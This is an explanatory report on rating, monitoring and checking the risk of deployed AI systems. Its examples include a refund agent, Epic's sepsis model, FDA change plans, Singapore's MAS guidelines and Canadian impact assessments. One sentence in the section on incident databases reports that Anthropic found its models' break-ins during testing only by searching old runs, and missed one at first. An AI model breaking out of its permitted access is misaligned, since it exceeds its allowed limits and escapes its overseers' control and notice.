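*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real rise.

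| Rise in the error rate | Checked cases for each version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | About 585 |
| 2% to 3% | About 3,800 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.02% to 0.2% | About 5,300 |

The last row shows the rise in wrong payments that get past both controls after the update, assuming the controls' misses are independent. Although the rise is tenfold, detecting it takes about nine times as many checks as detecting the rise in the agent's own errors, because so few wrong payments get past both controls. The formula is also only rough when so few errors are expected. The retailer will learn more quickly if it samples the agent's decisions before they reach the filter and tests the controls separately with planted failures.

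If clerks notice only 80% of wrong payments, they will measure a rise from 2% to 5% as a rise from 1.6% to 4%, which raises the number of cases the retailer needs for each version to about 740. A nightly test at the 5% significance level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the agent never changed, and staff would soon start ignoring the alarms. Repeating the test on fresh claims before anyone responds would remove most of these false alarms.

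Noticing a change late also costs money. If the residual loss rises from $200 to $2,000 a day and the retailer notices after two weeks, the extra loss is 14 × $1,800, or about $25,000. If the controls miss the same payments and the loss rises from $2,000 to $10,000 a day, the same delay costs $112,000.

Having clerks check 500 claims a day, at a minute each and $30 an hour, would cost about $250 a day. They would collect 585 cases in a little over a day, so the retailer might notice the update after two days instead of 14. In the milder case, that saves $21,600, enough to pay for 86 days of checking, so the checks would pay for themselves only if a change like this happened about four or more times a year. In the worse case, it saves $96,000, enough for just over a year of checking. The nightly set of test claims needs almost no staff time once it is written, so the retailer should start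 with those tests and use a smaller sample of real claims to monitor its customers.

Some faults would escape both. When Anthropic's servers misrouted requests in August 2025, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 traffic for more than three weeks and 16% at its peak. Suppose the refund agent had used that model and made mistakes on 20% of misrouted claims and 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate would have been 2.1% in the first weeks and 4.9% at the peak. A test with 585 cases would probably have detected the fault at its peak, but almost certainly not in the weeks before.

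### The Epic sepsis model

An unchanged model can also fail in a new setting. Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

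Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of these cases. It gave an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. The probability that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and random scoring would give 0.5.

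Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. If so, Epic's figures depended on local tuning, and a hospital could not rely on them until it had tuned and tested the model itself. The researchers also defined the onset of sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 because Covid-19 had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alarms. A separate study of 24 American hospitals found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since Covid patients were very ill, but a ward with a fixed number of nurses still had more alerts to answer.

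Epic later overhauled the model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022), the company adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. A record like the retailer's would now list "kinds of patient" as a critical dependency. Training on local data probably improves the fit, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model that needs its own evidence. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, a hospital would need about 4,500 stays to test its version on 300 cases.

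### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators face the same problem as the retailer's board, because a device maker that improves its software every few months cannot wait for a full review each time. In 2022, Congress authorised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for AI.

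The maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another. Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses about irregular heartbeats. Its plan might allow retraining on new recordings to reduce false alarms, as long as each new version still catches at least as many real problems on a specified test. The company can release only versions that pass the test, but it doesn't need to ask the FDA again before releasing them. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

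This goes further than the retailer's list of approved prompts, which covers only versions that somebody has already tested. The FDA approves a test that future versions must pass, so nobody has to predict how an unseen version will behave. However, the approach depends on how well the test catches unsafe versions. If a company tests 20 unsafe retrained versions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The plan also assumes that the maker controls its model, and a retailer that rents one cannot delay a supplier's overnight update until it passes the test.

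The EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so an employer that substantially modifies a rented tool for sorting job applicants could become responsible for the whole tool.

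The definition works well for a change of purpose, which is easy to see. It works less well for deciding when to test, because a provider often has to test an unplanned change to find out whether it affected compliance. A careful provider would therefore set its own triggers for testing and use the legal definition only to decide what to do with the results. New fraud stories and new patients fall outside the definition, since nobody has modified the system. The Act covers them through a separate duty to monitor high-risk systems after release.

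### American banks

From 2011, American banks had general guidance, known as SR 11-7, to validate models before use, monitor them afterwards, validate material changes and review each model at least once a year. A yearly review alone would be far too slow for the refund agent. An update that arrived on a random day would go unnoticed for six months on average, at an extra cost of about $330,000 even in the milder case. The guidance also included continuous monitoring, which would have suited the agent better.

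Srivastava notes that on 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank can, and probably should, still apply SR 11-7's principles to a refund agent, but it has to decide for itself what counts as a material change and how often to check for one.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and the final version on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, the final version applies to every financial institution and every form of AI, including generative AI and agents.

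The draft asked firms to rate both inherent and residual risk, which it called "risk materiality". Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, describes inherent risk as the level before "appropriate risk management controls" and residual risk as the level after them. That phrase leaves the baseline as uncertain as COSO's does. Firms had to keep residual risk within their risk appetite before deployment, and a designated control function made the final decision on classifications, according to a software vendor's article in Security Boulevard (2026).

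Each rating had to cover at least three dimensions: impact (the harm to customers and the firm if the AI fails), complexity (how intricate or novel the technology is), and reliance (how far the firm depends on the AI's output). If a bank rates reliance as low because a clerk makes the final decision, the clerk's work has already lowered the inherent rating. Counting the clerk again as a control would lower the residual rating for the same work.

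Under the draft, firms would control changes to AI in use, monitor all of it, including suppliers' AI, and retire systems that exceed the firm's risk tolerance. They would also periodically review the combined risk from all their AI, which could reveal a danger like the retailer's 40 systems on one model. According to Mondaq, the draft's detailed rules on suppliers included tests in the firm's own setting and with its own data, extra tests where a supplier discloses too little, plans for a supplier's failure, and contracts with audit rights and notice when a supplier introduces AI.

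ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 banks, asset managers and other financial firms in Asia, supported the general approach and objected to many details. Its members would bear the cost of strict rules, but several of its objections concern real difficulties.

Most ASIFMA members did not want complexity as a main dimension. They argued that a simple model affecting many clients can be high-risk while a complicated internal tool may be harmless, and that calling every AI agent "complex" would make the category useless for comparing them. They are right about the size of the harm, but complexity also helps predict how long a rating will stay accurate. A fixed rule that refunds any claim under $20 ignores how the claim is worded, whereas an agent may respond differently to different wordings. A firm could therefore leave complexity out of the inherent rating and use it to set earlier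 expiry dates on its evidence. ASIFMA's proposal to treat complexity as a secondary factor would allow this.

ASIFMA reported that firms face "frequent, unnotified changes" to the AI products they buy, which makes it hard to assess the effect of each update. It asked MAS to limit the notification rules to general-purpose AI providers under direct contract. It also asked that the guidelines as a whole cover only AI that firms buy, not AI that suppliers use in their own work. The complaint is fair, since a bank cannot assess an update it does not know about. But if the rules excuse firms from watching for these updates, nobody on the customer's side will do it. A firm can run nightly test claims without the supplier's cooperation, at least where it can send requests to the system itself.

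The draft also called for documentation detailed enough for an independent reviewer to understand, and potentially replicate, an AI system's development and results. ASIFMA called reproducing results unrealistic, especially for models that keep updating, and preferred auditable methods and processes. A reviewer who sends the refund agent the same claim twice may get two different answers, but the error rate is easier to reproduce. If the agent pays wrongly on 2% of claims, a second sample of 585 should contain about 12 mistakes, and one with 30 would show that something had changed. A standard requiring reproducible error rates could be met as long as the tested version remained available.

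The final MAS guidelines did not adopt the narrow scope for suppliers that ASIFMA wanted. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A firm is therefore accountable for a supplier's unannounced update, but it still needs a contract or a test to learn of it. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS lets firms tailor their approach to their own risks, which fits ASIFMA's general request for proportionality. Xinhua's summary mentions neither complexity nor reproducibility, so a firm that built its forms around the draft should compare the draft's paragraphs on both with the final wording before using them.

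ASIFMA got more of what it asked for on timing and agents. The draft proposed a single 12-month transition period, and ASIFMA asked MAS to consider a longer or phased one. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the final version from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. ASIFMA had also asked for guidance on systems made of several agents, and MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would help.

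Digital Policy Alert describes the 2027 requirements as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements as covering life cycle controls and capabilities. The draft put inherent and residual ratings in the first group, and monitoring, change management and the rules on suppliers in the second. If the final text keeps that arrangement, firms will have to rate their AI a year before the guidelines call for controls to detect changes in it. A bank can avoid this gap by putting expiry dates and triggers on its ratings from the start.

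## Checking a rating that someone else has produced

Suppose the retailer offers its refund agent to an online marketplace. The marketplace's buyer receives a one-page summary with the ratings "inherent risk: high" and "residual risk: low". The buyer took no part in the tests and can't repeat most of them before signing. Auditors, regulators and board members are usually in the same position, and have to judge ratings from the paperwork and from how the raters answer questions.

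### Six questions to ask

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Which version and which use did you rate? | A product name without a date, or somebody else's use |
| Which controls did you leave out of the inherent rating? | "All of them", or a different list from each person |
| What evidence supports each control you counted? | A policy document, or a test result without the number of tests |
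| How did you score the things you didn't know? | The file contains no unknowns |
| What would change the rating? | A review date but no list of events |
| Who gained from a low rating? | One person owns, rated and approved the system |

Asking the questions in this order saves time, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest irrelevant. The retailer rated its agent for 10,000 claims a day in one country. If the marketplace would send it 10 million a day from twelve countries, the ratings are for a different configured system, and good evidence about the filter won't make them apply to the marketplace's.

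When reviewing the evidence, the buyer should ask for counts, because nobody can check a statement like "the filter is effective". If the filter blocked 150 of 300 false claims, the buyer can ask to see all 300. A file on a rented model that lists nothing as "unknown" probably contains guesses.

For the fifth question, the buyer should also ask how close the rating is to the next band. If someone had a motive for a low rating, the buyer should start by checking the answers that kept it low, though the motive alone doesn't make the rating wrong.

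A reviewer who can't get enough access to check a rating should refuse to give a verdict. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a method in which outside reviewers interview everyone from executives to the people a system affects, and examine its data and code. The lowest of their four grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a supplier can't get a passable grade by withholding documents. The researchers have tried the method on only two systems and discussed it with six experts, but any buyer could use that grade in its own reviews.

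### Two completed Canadian assessments

Canadian departments publish their assessments, so anyone can use these questions to check a real one. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits, of which there are about 300,000 a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. Staff can then close those predicted to make no change and concentrate on the rest.

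Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools can approve the eligibility of a routine application but can't refuse one, and an officer makes the final decision. Both departments used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

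| | Employment: workload tool | Immigration: work-permit tools |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Machine learning | Rules written by staff |
| Risk score | 30 of 126 (24%) | 52 of 126 (41%) |
| Mitigation score | 29 of 46 (63%) | 35 of 46 (76%) |
| Score after any discount | 30 | 52 |
| Level | I | II |
| Extra points that would raise the level | 3 | 13 |

Neither department reached the 80% of mitigation points needed for a discount, so the mitigation answers did not change either level. Someone who subtracted 29 from 30 would wrongly conclude that safeguards had removed almost all of the workload tool's risk. Using the current maximum of 169 would also be wrong, because it would put the tool at 18%, well within Level I, when it was three points from Level II.

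Employment and Social Development Canada answered "no" to a question, worth three points, about whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The same official had answered "yes" in the department's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a closely similar model that sorted older claims. The two assessments' release dates on the Open Government Portal are less than ten months apart.

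If the department had answered "yes", the workload tool would have scored 33, or 26%, and been rated Level II. The department would then have needed an outside expert's review, a public notice and an analysis of how the tool affects different groups. Level I requires none of these. The "no" may be correct, but the department gave no reason for it.

The earlier model scored only 27 and was rated Level II, because the department used an older version of the questionnaire. The later model scored higher but was rated at a lower level. Readers therefore can't compare scores across versions, even for two tools that do nearly the same job.

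The evidence for the workload tool's low score is thin. The department pasted one paragraph, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical tasks, into six answers. Three of those answers were supposed to explain why the tool's effects would be brief and reversible, and why it would have little impact on people's rights, equality and privacy. The paragraph describes the tool's benefits when it works, but not what happens when it makes a mistake.

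The one performance figure the department gave is that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. This could mean that nine in ten of the claims it marks "no change" really have none. In that case the model may be no better than closing claims at random, since the earlier assessment put the chance of any change at around 10%. Or it could mean that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that have no change, which doesn't show how many of the closed claims belong to people who are underpaid.

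The department rated the impact on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". Its earlier assessment estimated that a person whose increase the model missed would lose $300 at the median and $900 on average. If the model closed 100,000 claims and 5% of the claimants were owed more, they would lose about $4.5 million in total. Neither assessment gives the real share, which a reader needs to judge the rating, so the 5% here is invented.

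Two other answers are hard to reconcile. The department reported that the tool exchanges data with other IT systems, which added four risk points, but it also claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. There may be an innocent explanation, such as staff analysing a separate copy of the data. Correcting either answer wouldn't change the level, but the contradiction suggests that nobody compared the answers before publication.

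The immigration assessment includes more detailed reasons, but its baseline is unclear. To justify "little to no impact" on rights, the department cited officer training, quality checks and regular reviews of the rules. These are controls, so the risk score already includes credit for them, and the department also earned mitigation points for similar safeguards. The score of 52 is therefore lower than the risk before controls.

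Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada also reasoned that tools which only approve people can't harm them. It was less confident about a sister tool for young people's work permits. In its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, it acknowledged a potential risk that officers would refuse more of the applications the tool does not approve.

Neither assessment marks any answer as unknown. Since unknowns take the lowest-scoring option, a reader can't tell a confident "no" from a guess. The assessments also don't identify which version of the tool the department rated.

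An official in the employment department's benefits branch completed the workload assessment, and the same part of the department built and uses the tool, so it had an interest in the rating. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that departments score themselves and don't have to work with the Treasury Board team that runs the questionnaire. A director on that team told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality.

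An independent review is of limited help in checking a rating. Data scientists from another department reviewed the sister tool, partly to identify the residual risk of operating it, but the published summary contains no residual rating. They worked from documents that the immigration department supplied and had no significant concerns, though they asked the department to make clear who would monitor the tool and how the department would stop officers from being too easily swayed by an automatic approval.

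Publication is still useful. An outsider can find the one answer that kept the workload tool at Level I. Kaye describes immigration lawyers who learned from a supporting analysis of the sister tool that travel history and country of origin affected how it sorted people. But nobody can tell from the two scores how often either tool is wrong today or how likely it is to change. The higher-scoring tools follow fixed rules, while the lower-scoring one is a machine-learning model. That ranking may be fair, since a work permit can matter more than a small benefit adjustment, but it doesn't show which system needs retesting sooner.

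### Whether separate raters agree

A rating should depend more on the system than on who happened to rate it. To test this, two teams can rate the same system without consulting each other. The share of ratings that match is a misleading measure, because people who guess will sometimes match too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

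A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects. They used the same written rules, the same frozen copy of each project and a scale from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. Chance alone would produce 32% agreement, given how often each assessor used each score, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or 0.41.

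In 97% of the pairs, the two scores were within one level of each other, which the researchers find reassuring. But by the same calculation, chance would put 68% within one level, and on a four-level scale one level can separate a weak control from a good one. The assessors disagreed most where a project's documents described a control but no file showed it working. One assessor scored a project's scanning for security flaws 0, and the other scored it 2. The third question in the buyer's list covers this kind of control.

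Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of threats to AI agents that make payments. Eight raters rescored threats for inherent risk, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original. Pairs of raters chose the same band about 92% of the time. Those figures don't correct for chance, and the raters had a detailed scoring formula, which left them fewer judgements to make. The result still suggests that people can rate inherent risk consistently when somebody has defined the threats and the method.

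Automated raters have similar trouble with judgement. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared AI models that graded the risk in medical chatbots' answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, to measure their agreement. Agreement on severity was 0.71 for statements about dosage, which are easy to recognise from the wording, but 0.19 for high-alert medicines, which take clinical judgement. Agreement on the overall risk score was 0.48. A buyer who sees only an overall score from an AI grader should therefore ask how it breaks down by category.

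These studies cover parts of an assessment, but none had separate teams produce both an inherent and a residual rating for the same AI system. Those teams would also have to choose the baseline and decide which harms to include, so their disagreements would probably be larger than the ones in these studies. The marketplace can run a small version of this test by giving two employees the retailer's file, without the ratings, and asking each to estimate the inherent and residual losses. If one estimates $2,000 a day and the other $40,000 for the same loss, the file doesn't yet support a rating.

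Raters can also agree perfectly on a rating that is useless. Huang and colleagues tried a rule that rated each system by its weakest relevant control. All five projects they studied then got the worst possible rating for all 54 types of attack, and those ratings didn't change when the researchers raised several controls to the top score. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), an official answer to a parliamentary inquiry, lists seven of the department's assessments, four for tools that use AI and three for tools that don't, all at Level II. Each rating may be correct, but a minister couldn't use them to decide which of the seven to examine first.

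### Whether higher ratings predict more harm

If ratings carry information about risk, systems with higher ratings should later have more incidents or worse ones. Banks are well placed to test this because they record both their self-assessments and their operational losses. A bank could take last year's residual ratings, unrevised, and check whether the processes it rated "high" lost more money this year than those it rated "low".

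Suppose 20% of the processes rated "high" and 10% of those rated "low" have a serious loss in a given year. By the earlier formula for noticing a rise in an error rate, the bank would need about 196 processes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The retailer has only 40 AI systems, so it would take about ten years to collect as many observations, and by then most of the systems would have changed.

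Ratings also affect how many incidents a company records. A company that rates a system "high" will usually add controls, so the system may have few incidents because the rating was right. The company may also monitor the system more closely and find problems that it would have missed in a system with a lower rating. The comparison works better if the company counts the failures that its controls catch. If the refund agent makes 200 wrong payments a day and the controls stop 190, the retailer should test the inherent rating against the 200 and the residual rating against the ten that got through.

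People who design assessment methods rarely claim that their methods have passed such a test. Huang and colleagues state that their ratings don't predict how often incidents will occur. Kim and colleagues think that proving their method effective would take a randomised study lasting several years. They also cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. A buyer should therefore treat a word such as "low" as an opinion until somebody has compared earlier ratings with what happened afterwards.

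### Why incident databases can't settle it yet

Public databases of AI incidents are incomplete evidence because they collect mostly what journalists and volunteers report. A benefits model that underpays a thousand people may never appear in them, although a chatbot that insults a customer may make the news. Companies can also miss their own incidents. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only by searching old test runs, and its first search overlooked one.

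A database also rarely shows how often people used the system. Suppose it holds 50 reports about a refund agent that handled 100 million claims and five about another that handled one million. The second agent would look ten times safer if we compared only the number of reports, but it has ten times as many reports per claim.

Finally, a researcher needs the rating that the system had before the incident, and most companies keep these ratings private. Canada is an exception, but Kaye counted only 22 published assessments there in 2024, nearly half from the immigration department. Even if all of those systems had complete incident records, 22 would be far too few for the comparison above. A rating made after the incident is no substitute, because the assessor would already know what went wrong.

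### Records that would allow the test

An organisation that wants to know whether its ratings predict anything could start by keeping:

- each rating with its date, baseline and configured system, unchanged after an incident
- the failure rate and loss that the assessor expected, as ranges
- the number of uses each month
- every known failure, including those that a control caught, with its cost and how somebody found it
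- the date of every change to the system
- the same records for systems that it has since retired

Someone who hasn't seen the ratings should judge how serious each failure was, since knowing that a system was rated "high" could make the same mistake look worse. The record should include retired systems because a company tends to shut down its worst ones, and leaving them out would make the remaining "high" ratings look like false alarms. A trade association or regulator could then combine records from many companies, since no single retailer has enough cases to check the ratings.

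Stating expected failure rates makes part of the test much faster. The retailer predicted that its agent would pay 2% of claims wrongly. A few days of checking can show whether that is still true, whereas a rating of "medium" might never be clearly wrong.

Some departments already collect much of this. The immigration department planned to have staff fully assess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week for its sister tool. If it published, alongside the original assessment, the number of applications the tool handled, the size of each sample and the mistakes staff found, outsiders could begin to check the rating against the tool's record.
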